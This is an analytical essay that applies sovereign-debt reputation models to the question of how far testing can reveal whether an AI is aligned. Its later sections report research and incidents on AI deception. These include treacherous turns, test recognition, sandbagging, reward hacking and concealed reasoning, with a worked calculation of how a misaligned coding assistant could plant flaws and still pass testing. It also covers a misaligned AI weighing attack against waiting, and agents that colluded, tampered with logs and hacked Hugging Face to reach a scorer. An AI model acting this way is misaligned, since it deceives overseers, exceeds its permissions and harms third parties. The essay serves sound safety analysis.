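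Replacing punishment with learning does not avoid the problem. Bulow and Rogoff say that their result holds even if lenders don't know the country's preferences exactly, as long as lenders can observe its actions and believe it would rather have more than less. A true commitment type, which pays because it dislikes breaking its word, does not meet this condition, so lenders could still lend to it. But an opportunist would no longer have a reason to imitate a commitment type. It would default as soon as saving looked better than paying, and lenders would discover its type much sooner than in the models of Kreps and Wilson or Milgrom and Roberts.

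The argument requires that the country can save safely and that its government wants to. *The Economics and Law of Sovereign Debt and Default* (Panizza, Sturzenegger and Zettelmeyer, 2009) describes models that drop the first assumption, in which a foreign bank may not honour its promises to a defaulter, for example because old creditors try to intercept the money. But courts usually protect a central bank's reserves from creditors, so many defaulters would have somewhere safe to save.

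The second assumption is easier to doubt, because real governments may need lenders precisely because they are bad at saving. In a model by Manuel Amador, parties that alternate in power save too little, because a rival may soon be spending the money. They still value access to credit, since they expect to return to office. Panizza and colleagues found that governments in emerging markets take more from private lenders when output is above its trend, even after subtracting what they add to their reserves. The country in the example should do the opposite in good years.

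Bulow and Rogoff also point out that lenders care which courts have jurisdiction over a loan, and choose courts in the major creditor countries. If reputation alone secured the loan, a court in the debtor's country should do just as well. This is good evidence that legal rights matter, though Blanchard's interviews suggested that creditors also value a court for the information it brings out.

### Trust outside the loan market

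Harold Cole and Patrick Kehoe accept that a government that defaults can save the unpaid money instead of borrowing again, but they argue that savings can't replace trust in its other dealings. In their 1998 model, as Panizza and colleagues describe it, "honest" governments always repay and "normal" ones sometimes don't. Neither the lenders nor a second group that deals with the government, such as workers, knows which type it is. When the government defaults on its lenders, the workers conclude that it is probably not honest and stop trusting it.

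The reply works only if both groups are judging the same trait. If a government could be honest with workers and dishonest with foreigners, workers would have little reason to react to a default. The other relationship must also be one that savings cannot replace. In the harvest example, the gain from defaulting is worth 105, the same as the payment the country refused to make. Suppose foreign companies' investments are worth 10 a year to the country, or 200 at an interest rate of 5%. If a default drives all these companies away, the country loses more than it gains, so it pays. If they see a default as only weak evidence of how the government will treat them, and withdraw 40% of their investment, the country loses 80, so it defaults. The country pays only if the damage outside lending exceeds about half of what the investment is worth.

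Bulow and Rogoff had allowed for this possibility. They noted that a default might start a trade war, and that the country could then borrow up to the cost of that war. The size of the damage elsewhere remains in dispute.

Peru under President Alan García shows both the damage and how hard it is to trace the cause. According to GlobalCapital's *Rewriting history*, García announced in his first government that Peru would spend no more than 10% of its export earnings on debt service. The IMF called the government "irresponsible" and cut it off, which made a disastrous economy worse. When García returned to office in 2006, after 16 years and several other governments, some private investors still had doubts about him, and his new government wanted an agreement with the IMF to reassure them. But García had also tried to nationalise Peru's banks in 1987, which gave investors more direct evidence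 than unpaid foreign debts of how he might treat them.

Brazil is a case of the opposite kind. Before Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva won the presidency in 2002, investors worried about his attitude to property rights and business as well as to debt. That year the stock market lost a third of its value before the election, and the spread on Brazil's debt passed 20 percentage points. Lula then cut the budget and kept paying the debt. Sandleris (2016), in *The Costs of Sovereign Default*, interprets the payments as a costly signal to investors and entrepreneurs in general. If that is right, Lula was using his conduct towards one group to change the beliefs of another, as in Cole and Kehoe's model.

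Wider evidence on whether default causes a general loss of trust is mixed. Sandleris reports that after a default a country's trade falls by about 3.2% a year for five years, and that foreign lenders cut credit to its private companies for more than two years after the restructuring. Companies that owed nothing to the government's creditors suffer too, which is consistent with both a general loss of trust and a default that reveals a weak economy. Sandleris criticises Cole and Kehoe for focusing on reputation and neglecting this second, more direct effect of information. Fuentes and Saravia find that only investors from the unpaid creditor countries withdrew. This is harder to reconcile with a general loss of trust, because a government that had shown itself to be dishonest should have worried investors everywhere.

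### Several reputations at once

Downs and Jones (2002) argue in *Reputation, Compliance, and International Law* that most states have many reputations, which differ by subject and by partner. States' records vary widely from one agreement to another, whereas a single trait such as honesty should make a state about equally reliable in all of them. At the time, the United States was behind on its dues to the United Nations but had paid its bills at NATO. Officials in each organisation knew about both records but planned around the one that affected them.

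They explain this by arguing that the cost of keeping an agreement varies, and that a state breaks the agreement when the cost exceeds what the agreement is worth to it. A breach of one agreement should therefore change expectations about another only if similar events drive the costs of both and the state values the other agreement no more than the one it broke. Suppose that a recession raises the cost of keeping each of two trade agreements to 30. The state breaks the one that is worth 20 to it and keeps the one worth 100. The partner in the more valuable agreement has little reason to fear a breach. If the state had broken the more valuable agreement, the partner in the other could be almost certain that the state would break that one too.

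When Haitian security forces turned away American troops trying to land at Port-au-Prince, an American official reportedly called it a blow to the country's credibility. Downs and Jones doubt that this made anyone in Germany worry about American protection, since Germany mattered far more to the United States than Haiti did. A small ally in Haiti's position had better reason to worry. Reputation therefore protects strong partners more than weak ones, at least in agreements that a state can break with one partner at a time, such as alliances and trade deals.

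If they are right, part of what looks like an actor's type depends on its relationship with the other party. A government may be a stalwart towards the bank it depends on and a lemon towards a creditor it will never need again. Lenders would still be right to learn from its conduct, but they would have to consider how much the government valued the creditor it failed to pay.

New states and new regimes are an exception, because observers have no separate records for them yet. Downs and Jones compare them to a teenager, new to the neighbourhood, who fails to build a website he promised. A neighbour who hardly knows him may not trust him with the house keys either, whereas one who has employed him for years concludes only that he is bad at programming. Tomz's new borrowers are like the newcomer, so a breach of any kind should damage their reputation more than it would a seasoned borrower's.

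Governments sometimes respond to a breach in one field by withdrawing from another. This could reflect distrust, which would be evidence for a single reputation, or it could be punishment. Downs and Jones offer a way to distinguish the two. Partners who distrust a state should cut back where its next breach would hurt them most, while partners who are punishing it should cut back where this hurts the state most. The United States threatened to oppose China's entry to the World Trade Organization over human rights but did not threaten to keep it out of environmental or arms agreements, which looks more like punishment. The test would be useful for lending too, although the same cutback will often hurt both sides.

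Downs and Jones's theory requires observers to estimate what each agreement is worth to a state and what drives its costs. They concede that governments may not be able to make such fine distinctions. An observer who can't make them has some reason to rely on a rougher, more general opinion of the state.

### How far a breach of international law spreads

The legal scholar Andrew Guzman gives reputation a much larger role. According to Brewster, Guzman argues in *How International Law Works* (2008) that concern for reputation is a major reason why states obey international law. The damage from a breach weakens in subjects further from the one where it occurred, but it is rarely confined to one subject. A state that breaks a treaty has probably shown that it cares less about the future, which makes it a worse partner in other fields too. Other states sacrifice nothing to impose this penalty,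 because they only revise their beliefs.

Brewster objects that a breach can also make observers expect better conduct elsewhere. If a Green party wins an election and breaks a trade agreement that limits environmental rules, other states may well conclude that the country will now keep its environmental treaties more faithfully. Observers can use the breach to distinguish governments by their policies, but they learn little about whether those governments are patient or keep their word. Guzman's inference is sound only when observers can't find a more specific explanation for the breach, and an election often provides one.

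Guzman and Brewster also disagree about problems such as climate change, where every state shares the benefits of an agreement. Guzman thinks reputation works well there because so many states can lower their opinion of a violator. Brewster replies that those states can do little with their lower opinion. If they excluded a country that missed its Kyoto Protocol targets from the next climate treaty, they would harm themselves by leaving it free to pollute. To deter anyone, the lower opinion would have to affect other subjects, such as trade or security, and Guzman admits that such effects can be weak. A lender is in a much better position because it protects itself by refusing a loan.

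Brewster's most serious complaint is that Guzman's account fits any outcome. In 2002 the Bush administration raised tariffs on steel in violation of world trade law. The theory could be read to mean that this damaged American credibility in every kind of agreement for years, or that it affected only what others expected of one administration in a few politically sensitive industries. Guzman gives no way to choose between these readings before seeing the result.

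Downs and Jones's conditions are more useful here because they predict where a breach should matter and where it shouldn't. Researchers can also measure how far the reputational damage from a breach extends, at least between similar promises. Argentina's false inflation figures cheated the holders of one kind of bond and also raised the spread on another kind, a clear effect between two promises by the same government to similar investors. A comparable test for less closely related promises would be to check whether a country's spreads rise when it unexpectedly breaks a trade or human rights treaty that has no bearing on its ability to pay.

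## Whether an AI has a type that its conduct could reveal

Much like a lender, anyone deciding how far to rely on an AI system can see how it has behaved so far but needs to know how it will behave when more is at stake. Researchers distinguish an aligned system, which pursues what its developers intend, from a misaligned one, which pursues something else and may deceive people to get it. A misaligned system that behaves well to win trust corresponds to the opportunist in the lending models.

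The comparison doesn't require an AI system to have a mind, only to behave as if it were reasoning about who is watching. *AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour* (Kovařík, Petersen and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of Volkswagen's diesel cars, whose software detected emissions tests and switched to a cleaner mode during them. A regulator who tested such a car learned little about what it emitted on the road.

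### Goals, habits and personas

The closest equivalent of a borrower's type in an AI system would be a stable goal. The system would pursue that goal even in untested situations, so observers who identified the goal could predict how the system would act in them. A trained habit allows much narrower predictions. A model that has learned never to reveal passwords may still reveal home addresses. A tester who mistook the habit for general discretion would make the same error as a lender who attributed repayments to a borrower's honesty when they were due to good harvests.

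*The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) describes another possibility for large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as Anthropic's Claude. A model first learns to predict text, which requires it to imitate many kinds of people and fictional characters. Later training refines one of these characters, the helpful Assistant that users talk to. If this is right, the type belongs mainly to the Assistant, and each training example is evidence about what sort of character the Assistant is.

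The theory explains an experimental result. When researchers trained models to write insecure code in answer to simple programming requests, the models also began to say they wanted to harm people or take over the world. A person who slips security holes into code is more likely than most to be malicious, so the training pushed the Assistant towards a malicious character. Training on the same code did not have this effect when the requests explicitly asked for insecure code. Such a request gives an innocent reason for writing the code, much as lenders in Grossman and Van Huyck's model excuse a default when they can see that a disaster caused it.

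Downs and Jones argued that a state's breach in one field need not affect expectations in another. But when researchers trained AI models to behave badly in one narrow task, the models also behaved badly in many others, so a tester who catches a model planting security holes has reason to worry about its conduct in other tasks too. A model that cheats on a test without such training may have a narrower reason, and its cheating would then be weaker evidence about its character.

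Marks and colleagues leave open whether the model underlying the Assistant has aims of its own. The model might use the Assistant as a mask for such aims, or it might have no aims and run the character like an operating system runs a program. If the Assistant is a mask, its good conduct is imitation, and even a long record of it reveals little about the model.

A persona can also change with the prompt, the text a model receives before it answers. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model turns hostile under one prompt in a thousand. A hundred tests with randomly chosen prompts would have a 90% chance of missing this, but users would meet the hostile persona about 10,000 times in ten million uses. It would be hard to call this model simply aligned or misaligned. In the AXRP podcast interview *Guive Assadi on AI Property Rights* (2026), Assadi limits the case for property rights to AI systems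 whose desires persist across contexts, a condition that Claude Opus 4.5 did not meet, in Assadi's view.

### Weights, versions, copies and developers

Just as a state's type could belong to a leader or a whole country, an AI's type could belong to several things. The most natural candidate is the weights, the numbers a model learns in training, which all its copies share. But users deal with a version of the model that combines the weights with standing instructions, tools and filters, and its developer can change the instructions, tools or filters without changing the weights. Each running copy, working on one conversation or one long task, also builds up its own memory and may come to behave differently from other copies.

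Retraining can change an AI's type, much as a coup can change a government's. Observers usually hear about a coup, but a developer can update a model without telling its users.

When a thousand copies of an AI pass the same test, their results are not independent evidence, because a flaw that lets one copy hide its aims lets all of them do so. But if testers catch one copy cheating, they learn something about every other copy, including those already at work in banks and hospitals, whereas lenders learn less about Brazil from a default by Peru.

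*Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (2020) describes reputation as an asset that an agent can use as collateral for good behaviour. This works only if others can identify the agent and the agent cares about losing its reputation. A state that defaults can't easily start again under another name, but someone could copy an AI agent and run it under a new name with a clean record. A copy that will shut down at the end of a conversation also loses nothing when the model's reputation suffers, unless it cares about the other copies.

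Users of a new model may therefore rely on the developer's reputation, as London investors relied on Rothschild's in the 1820s. A developer with many products to sell has more to lose than any single copy of a model. But if it faces competitors, it also has a reason to release a doubtful model, just as lesser banks had a reason to sell doubtful bonds.

### Good conduct while weak

The philosopher Nick Bostrom called one especially hard case for inference the treacherous turn. LessWrong's *Treacherous Turn* describes an AI that cooperates while it is weak and pursues its own aims once nobody can stop it. While it is weak, it gains more from cooperation than from force, and bad conduct might lead its operators to shut it down or change its goals. An aligned AI would also cooperate during this period, so the two types pool, as in the early rounds of Kreps and Wilson's model, and observers could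 not tell them apart however many good acts they saw.

Such an AI resembles a fair-weather borrower that has never been through a slump, whose record reveals little about how it would behave in one. The AI case is worse in two ways. First, slumps happen whether or not anyone lends, but people give a trusted AI more access and less supervision, which adds to its power. Trusting it may therefore create the conditions in which its record is no longer a guide. Second, lenders usually survive a default and can charge more next time, whereas people may not get another chance after a successful treacherous turn.

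The argument also requires the AI to understand its situation, care about the distant future and never slip. Yet Stastny, Järviniemi and Shlegeris (2025), in *Making deals with early schemers*, point out that a misaligned model too weak to take over should expect its developer to replace it with a more capable one. Such a model has reason to wait mainly if a later model will share its aims or reward its help.

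Suppose an early model has a 1% chance of success if it acts now, and a later model will have a 30% chance. If there is a 50% chance that the later model shares its aims, waiting gives those aims a 15% chance of success. If developers vary the training so much that the chance of shared aims falls to 2%, waiting gives them only a 0.6% chance, and the early model does better to act now, while people can probably still stop it. Stastny and colleagues mention varied training as one possible measure. It would make some misaligned models reveal themselves sooner, but by encouraging them to act on their aims.

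### How much a passed test reveals

The value of a test depends heavily on evaluation awareness, an AI model's ability to tell a test from real use. In an example with invented numbers, an aligned model passes each test with probability 0.99, because it sometimes makes mistakes. A misaligned model passes with probability 0.7 if it does not recognise the test, and always passes if it does. Observers initially think the model is equally likely to be aligned or misaligned, and it then passes 20 independent tests.

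If a misaligned model recognises a share r of the tests, it passes each one with probability 0.7 + 0.3r. After 20 passes, the odds that the model is aligned are

(0.99 / (0.7 + 0.3r))^20 to 1.

| Share of tests that a misaligned model recognises | Its chance of passing each test | Odds of alignment after 20 passes |
|---|---|---|
| None | 70% | about 1,000 to 1 |
| 50% | 85% | 21 to 1 |
| 80% | 94% | 2.8 to 1 |
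| All | 100% | 0.8 to 1 |

If a misaligned model would recognise 80% of tests, testers would need about 134 passes to reach odds of 1,000 to 1 that the model is aligned. If it would recognise all of them, a perfect record counts slightly against alignment, because an aligned model might have failed a test by mistake. A failure is more informative than a pass. At 80% recognition, a misaligned model is six times as likely as an aligned one to fail a test, so 19 passes and one failure leave the odds at more than 2 to 1 against alignment.

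These figures assume that each test has an independent chance of fooling a misaligned model. If 80% of misaligned models instead recognised every test and the rest recognised none, 20 passes would leave the odds about even, and more tests of the same kind would not help. Testers would need a new kind of test that the first group did not recognise.

Retraining also weakens a good test result. Suppose testers have reached odds of 1,000 to 1 that a model is aligned, and the developer then retrains it in a way that has a 10% chance of giving it a new disposition, equally likely to be aligned or misaligned. The odds fall to about 19 to 1, even though the model has done nothing wrong.

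### Tests that look like real work

Unlike a government paying a debt, an AI may not know whether its task is real, because its developer can erase its memory between tasks and give it tests that look like real work. *Imperfect Recall and AI Delegation* (Chen, Ghersengorin and Petersen, 2024) shows that such tests can expose some misaligned systems and make the rest behave better in real use, since any task might be a test.

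Kovařík and colleagues consider a coding assistant that faces 1,000 tests and then 10,000 real tasks. The company thinks the assistant is equally likely to be aligned or misaligned, and releases it only if no test reveals a deliberate security flaw. If a misaligned assistant planted flaws in 1% of its tasks, in tests and real tasks alike, a clean record would reduce the odds of misalignment to less than 1 in 20,000. If it could always tell tests from real tasks, a clean record would not change the odds.

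Now suppose that it cannot tell them apart and gains only from the flaws it plants in real tasks. If it plants a flaw in each task with probability p, it will want to maximise

(1 − p)^1000 × 10,000p,

which is its chance of passing every test times the number of flaws it will plant if released. The best choice of p is 1/1001. A misaligned assistant then has a 37% chance of passing, and if it passes it plants about ten flaws in real use. By Bayes' rule, the company should still think that an assistant with a clean record has a 27% chance of being misaligned.

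Ten times as many tests would hardly change the 27%. The assistant would plant flaws a tenth as often, so it would still pass about 37% of the time and would plant only about one flaw after release. The extra tests would improve its conduct, but the company would learn almost nothing more about its type from them. By the same formula, an assistant that valued honest work on a real task even 0.1% as much as planting a flaw would never plant one, and the company would never learn its type.

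This protection fails if the assistant sometimes gets proof that a task is real. If 1% of real tasks contain such proof, the assistant can plant flaws only in those tasks, about 100 in total, and still pass every test, however many the company runs. Kovařík and colleagues also warn that a misaligned assistant may choose harms that testers don't recognise as harms.

### Advantages that lenders never had

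Testers can put copies of the same model in the same situation thousands of times and change one detail at a time. For example, they can check whether a model admits a mistake when doing so has no downside, and again when it means failing the task. Nobody can rerun the 1930s with a poorer Argentina to find out whether it paid its debts because of its character or because it could afford to. Testers can even create the equivalent of a slump by making a model believe that it could escape supervision, though they learn little if the model recognizes the scenario as a test.

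Developers can also examine how a model got its disposition. They have its training data and can look for examples that reward dishonesty, whereas lenders know little about how a finance minister grew up.

Researchers can also look inside the model. Anthropic's *Persona vectors* describes patterns of activity in a model's neural network that control its character traits. Marks and colleagues report that some internal features are strongly active when a model reads about people being secretive or flattering. When researchers artificially activated these features, the Assistant became secretive or flattering too.

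Suppose, as an invented example, that a detector based on such features flags 90% of misaligned models and 5% of aligned ones. If it does not flag a model, the odds that the model is aligned rise by a factor of 9.5. Passing 20 tests raises the odds by less than this when a misaligned model recognises 80% of them. If the two kinds of evidence were independent, together they would give odds of alignment of about 27 to 1.

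Kovařík and colleagues caution that advanced systems might also learn to defeat such inspections, although this may be harder than passing an ordinary test. The danger is greatest if developers train a model until the detector stops flagging it, because the result may be a misaligned model that evades the detector.

Lenders have one advantage over testers because they can use a long history of defaults to estimate how often governments fail to pay. Nobody has a comparable collection of AI systems known to have become misaligned by accident. Researchers can deliberately create misaligned models and measure how often they pass a test, but they can't be sure that the results apply to models misaligned by accident. The 70% and 90% in the examples are therefore the hardest numbers to replace with real ones.

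People can partly protect themselves from an AI without knowing its type. *Friend or Foe* (2025) models a designer who cannot tell whether an AI adviser has helpful or harmful goals. The designer limits the damage it can do by controlling what it knows and how much it may decide. Lenders did something similar when they took control of a borrower's customs duties.

### Whether a much stronger AI would need trust

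Bulow and Rogoff argued that a country able to save abroad does not need a good reputation with lenders. A powerful AI might not need a good reputation either, because it might be able to take things that a weaker AI could get only by earning trust.

*AI Rights for Human Safety* (Salib and Goldstein 2026) starts from a game in which humans and a misaligned AI can each attack the other or leave it alone. If neither attacks, each gets 3,000. If only one attacks, it gets 5,000 and the other gets nothing. If both attack, each gets 1,000. Attacking is better for each side whatever the other does, so both attack. Salib and Goldstein propose giving AI systems the right to make contracts, own property and sue. The two sides could then trade, each gaining 3 per trade. After 1,667 trades, each would have more than the 5,000 it could get by attacking.

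They leave out discounting and suggest that including it would generally only increase the number of trades required. But if either side is too impatient, no number of trades is enough. If each trade is worth δ times as much as the one before, trading for ever is worth 3/(1 − δ), which exceeds the 5,000 from attacking only if δ is above 0.9994. With one trade a day, a party that values next year at less than about 80% of this year would rather attack. The payoffs are only illustrative, but patience matters here as much as it does in Cabral's lending game.

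In Cabral's terms, this mechanism is trust rather than reputation, because both sides know the payoffs and have nothing to learn about each other. Beliefs about type still matter, because mutual attack remains a stable outcome even with trade, so each side has to judge whether the other intends to keep the peace. As in the chain-store puzzle, a foreseeable end is also a problem. In AXRP's *Peter Salib on AI Rights for Human Safety* (2025), Salib accepts that if both sides could predict that trade would soon stop being worthwhile, they would have reason to fight now.

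Salib and Goldstein argue that an AI would have to be extremely powerful before it had no reason to cooperate. If a war would destroy 20% of all resources and each side had an even chance of winning, each could expect 40% from fighting, so both would prefer a peaceful split that gave them more than that. Even an AI that was better than humans at everything might want to hire them. Salib's example is a tax lawyer who earns $2,000 an hour and could do her own tax return in half an hour. She gains by paying a slower preparer $300 to do it in an hour, because she can earn $1,000 in the half hour she saves.

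The example shows that a powerful AI could gain from trade, but not that it would gain more from trade than from conquest. If it were 95% sure of winning a war that destroyed only 5% of resources, it could expect 90% of everything, so it would accept a peaceful split only if it got at least that much. Salib and Goldstein also accept that trade could stop being worthwhile if people used up energy or other resources that the AI needed more. An AI that no longer needed trust would have no reason to imitate an aligned one. Its conduct would then reveal its type, but people might no longer be able to do much about it.

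### Deals and the type of the humans

Stastny and colleagues propose paying early misaligned models to admit that they are misaligned or to help make later models safe. A foundation would hold the money on the model's behalf. They focus on weaker systems because a powerful AI might ignore any offer and try to take over.

A comment on their post suggests using a model's response to such an offer as evidence of its type. Suppose that 30% of misaligned models accept and reveal themselves, while 1% of aligned ones accept by mistake. An acceptance multiplies the odds of misalignment by 30, while a refusal lowers them by only about 30%, because most models of both types refuse. A generous reward might also tempt an aligned model to pretend to be misaligned, for example to raise money for a good cause. The comments also suggest paying more for convincing evidence of misalignment than for a bare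 admission.

Some of the things an AI can sell are easier to check than others. *A taxonomy of barriers to trading with early misaligned AIs* notes that people can verify some evidence of misalignment at once, such as a hidden flaw that the AI points out in its own code. They may not be able to judge the quality of its safety research for years, and a promise not to take over is even harder to verify. The simplest deals also depend less on the AI having a lasting type, because a single running copy can point out a flaw even if other copies would behave differently.

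The AI also has to judge the people making the offer, which is difficult because developers can train false beliefs into a model and fake the documents it reads. People also remember whatever the model revealed in a negotiation, which the model itself usually forgets. The tests that help people judge an AI make it harder for the AI to judge their offers, because a model that has faced many realistic tests has good reason to suspect that an offer is another test. If it would gain 100 from accepting a real offer and lose 5 from revealing itself in a fake one, it should accept only if it thinks the offer has at least about a 5% chance of being real.

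*A taxonomy of barriers* proposes evidence that would cost more to fake than the deal would cost to honour. An AI that does AI research for its developer needs accurate knowledge of the field to be useful, so it may have a good idea of what developers can fake. This helps only partly, because the developers might have falsified that knowledge too. Payments that the AI can check and people can't take back would reduce its need to trust anyone.

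Salib and Goldstein expect an AI to doubt promises that require sacrifice from humans, such as a promise never to shut it down. Humans also have a motive to attack while they are still stronger. A promise of contract rights is more credible because humans gain from the trades too. Granting those rights would also signal, perhaps at some sacrifice to humans, that they intend to cooperate.

An AI would also have to consider who made the promise. One company cannot bind its government or later generations, and its own management may change. People could build a record by keeping small deals with today's models, which *A taxonomy of barriers* describes as one benefit of such deals. But small promises are easy to keep, so a later AI asking for a large payment might give that record no more weight than a lender gives to a borrower's payments in good times.

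## What tests and incidents have revealed about AI systems

Since 2025, researchers have deliberately trained AI models to be misaligned and measured how well observers could detect this. In 2026, developers also published detailed accounts of unplanned misbehavior by AI agents, which are models that carry out long tasks with little supervision. The experiments are easier to interpret because the researchers know what they trained the model to do. The incidents are closer to ordinary use, but observers have to infer the model's disposition from its behavior.

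### Does one bad act predict others?

In the insecure-code experiment described earlier, bad conduct spread from one narrow task to unrelated ones, which researchers call emergent misalignment. Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Misalignment*, trained OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of insecure code and then asked it questions unrelated to code. On eight questions the researchers had selected, it gave misaligned answers about 20% of the time, while the original model gave none. On a longer list they had fixed in advance, the figure was about 6%.

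The lower figure is the better guide for a tester who doesn't know which questions to ask. If each question had a 6% chance of exposing the misalignment, a tester who asked 20 questions would still miss it 29% of the time. Betley and colleagues also trained a version that wrote insecure code only when the prompt contained a particular phrase. Its answers to questions unrelated to code were also misaligned only when the phrase was present, so a tester who didn't know the phrase would have seen an ordinary model.

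Later work supports the idea that the training changes which character the model plays. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) found a pattern of activity inside GPT-4o that was strongest when the model read the words of morally dubious characters. Strengthening the pattern made the model misaligned, and weakening it reduced the misalignment. Training on a few hundred examples of good conduct also undid the misalignment, and a disposition this easy to remove counts as the model's type only until the next round of training.

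Cheating is a more realistic case than insecure code, which no developer trains a model to write. In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues (2025) let a model learn to cheat on programming tasks that Anthropic had used in real training. The model then misbehaved in other ways. For example, when the researchers asked it to help build a detector for cheating, it tried to sabotage the work in 12% of attempts. Ordinary safety training made it behave well in conversation but left much of the misbehaviour in agent tasks, so its behaviour in conversation was poor evidence of how it would behave in those tasks.

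When the training prompts said that cheating was acceptable, the model cheated just as much, but its misbehaviour elsewhere fell by 75–90%. An observer who catches a model cheating should find out what its instructions allowed before judging its character.

### How often models recognise a test

In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, Needham, Edkins and colleagues (2025) showed models 1,000 transcripts from 61 sources. Some came from tests and others from real use, and the models were asked how likely each was to be a test. Given one transcript of each kind, the best model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, would assign the higher likelihood to the test transcript 83% of the time, compared with 92% for the human comparison group and 50% for guessing. Both humans and models did better on transcripts of agent tasks than on conversations.

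An 83% score could be enough to defeat a test. If the model's ratings for tests and for real tasks follow bell curves of equal width, a misaligned model that behaved well whenever it had any real suspicion could catch 95% of tests and still judge it safe to misbehave in about 38% of real tasks. At the human level of 92%, that share would rise to about 63%. In the earlier test-recognition example, 20 passes from a model that recognised 95% of tests would raise the odds of alignment by only about 11%.

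Needham and colleagues asked the models directly, so their result shows that models can recognise tests but not whether they use this ability. *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (Schoen, Nitishinskaya and colleagues, 2025) provides evidence that some do. The researchers trained OpenAI's o3 model not to act covertly, and the rate of covert actions in their tests fell from 13% to 0.4%. But the model's reasoning often mentioned that it might be in a test. When the researchers varied how much it did so, covert actions became less common as this awareness increased and more common as it decreased. They could not rule out that part of the improvement came from the model recognising the tests.

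Developers now report evaluation awareness in system cards, the documents that accompany a new model. In September 2025 Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 4.5 voiced suspicion of a test in about 13% of transcripts from its automated audits. This figure is best read as a minimum, because a model can suspect a test without writing it down. eWeek's *GPT-6 Astra* (2026) reports that a year later OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra controls its written reasoning better than its predecessor did and is substantially harder to monitor through it.

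Testers may also learn only later how weak their evidence was. Cheng (2026) notes in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* that Gemini 3.1 Pro can control its written reasoning unusually well, and that nobody knew this when it was released because the benchmark that measures it did not exist yet.

### Searching for a planted goal

If a model's conduct is unreliable evidence, auditors can examine its training and internals. Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* by giving a model a secret goal of pleasing the automated graders used in training, including by exploiting their flaws. The researchers invented 52 flaws, such as a liking for chocolate in recipes, and taught the model about all of them but trained it to exploit only some. The model exploited the others as well, which suggests that it had acquired something more like a goal than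 a collection of habits.

Four teams that did not know the goal then tried to find it. Three could search the training data and look inside the model, and all three succeeded within three days. The fourth could only talk to the model and failed. Four teams and one model are too few for a reliable success rate, but the result is consistent with the idea that conduct alone reveals little. It also makes the method look somewhat better than it is, because the researchers had planted the goal partly through documents that described it, which an auditor could find.

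Human auditors are slow, so Anthropic built AI agents to do the same job. *Building and Evaluating Alignment Auditing Agents* (Bricken, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports that a single agent found the planted goal in 13% of attempts, and that pooling the findings of many agents raised this to 42%. An audit that finds nothing is therefore weak evidence that a model has no hidden goal. If the chance of there being no hidden goal was 50% before the audit, a clean result would raise it to only 63%, even if the audit had a 42% chance of finding a hidden goal and never raised a false alarm.

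*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) widened the exercise to 56 models with 14 kinds of hidden behaviour. Some tools that worked well on their own did not help an auditing agent much, and success depended heavily on how the researchers had planted the behaviour. An auditor of a real model doesn't know whether it has a hidden goal or how the goal got there, so the auditor can't tell which success rate applies. In a related exercise, the UK's AI Security Institute found that auditors could not reliably identify models trained to hide their abilities.

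### How a penalty can spoil the evidence

Models often write out their reasoning before they answer, and for now this reasoning is some of the best evidence about why they act as they do. It stays useful only while a model has no incentive to leave anything out. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) describes a small training run, separate from any released model, that penalised the model for what it wrote in its reasoning.

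The problem was reward hacking, getting a high score through a shortcut that defeats the purpose of the task. According to the passage Cheng quotes, signs of hacking in the model's solutions rose by 26% during the run, while hacking-related words in its reasoning became 61% less frequent. Someone who judged the model by its reasoning would have wrongly concluded that it was hacking less. The share of shortcuts it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% at the start to 36.4% by the end.

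The penalty made a solution's silence about hacking weaker evidence that it was honest. If honest solutions never mention hacking, silence was at first about 9 times (1/0.112) as likely from an honest solution as from a hacked one, but less than 3 times as likely by the end. If the model hacked 10% of its tasks at the start, and therefore 12.6% at the end, the hacked share of solutions that didn't mention hacking would have risen from about 1.2% to 5%.

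Talk of hacking stayed roughly constant in a comparable run where the training process had no access to the reasoning. The penalty therefore probably caused the silence in the other run, although one pair of small runs cannot show how large the effect would be elsewhere. OpenAI found that it had accidentally graded the reasoning of several of its models and saw no clear loss of this kind, but said it might have missed subtler effects. The damage may depend on how strong the pressure is.

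The result also explains why a visible fault can be worth keeping for a while. Lenders would lose in the same way if they fined governments for publishing high inflation figures, because governments would then publish lower figures whatever happened to prices.

### Why the agents attacked Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents running at OpenAI broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The fullest account of their reasoning is METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). METR, which tests AI systems, sent two of its staff to OpenAI for six days, along with a colleague from Redwood Research, a safety research group. The three had about 1,300 transcripts, including the agents' written reasoning, and over 70,000 messages and files the agents had sent one another.

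The agents were taking a hacking test called ExploitGym. Each had to retrieve a piece of data from a target program using one specified flaw. The test's developers estimate that 30–40% of the targets cannot be broken that way. Agents with impossible tasks began looking for ways to cheat, found that they could leave messages for one another, and started working together.

Within hours, the agents had worked out how to produce the data without breaking into anything. They did not submit it because they believed the scorer would read their transcripts and disqualify them. Some agents looked for ways to tamper with the record of their actions, and others looked for information about the scorer, which they hoped to find at Hugging Face. About 700 of the roughly 1,200 agents that used the message board took part in the attack. OpenAI was not checking the transcripts, so the agents could have passed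 by submitting the data they already had.

METR used AI to sort the reasons that 100 agents gave in their reasoning as they joined. An agent could give several.

| Reason for joining | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| Solutions, or records of earlier attempts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or passwords | 66 |
| Seeing what they could find | 44 |
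| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

The main motive was the scorer for about 60 of them, and solutions or earlier attempts for about 30. The investigators did not have time to check this breakdown closely, and they thought the two motives were often hard to tell apart. Still, this breakdown differs from the first public account, which The Decoder reported as the agents breaking in to steal solutions. OpenAI later described the attack as a byproduct of the models' attempts to solve the tests.

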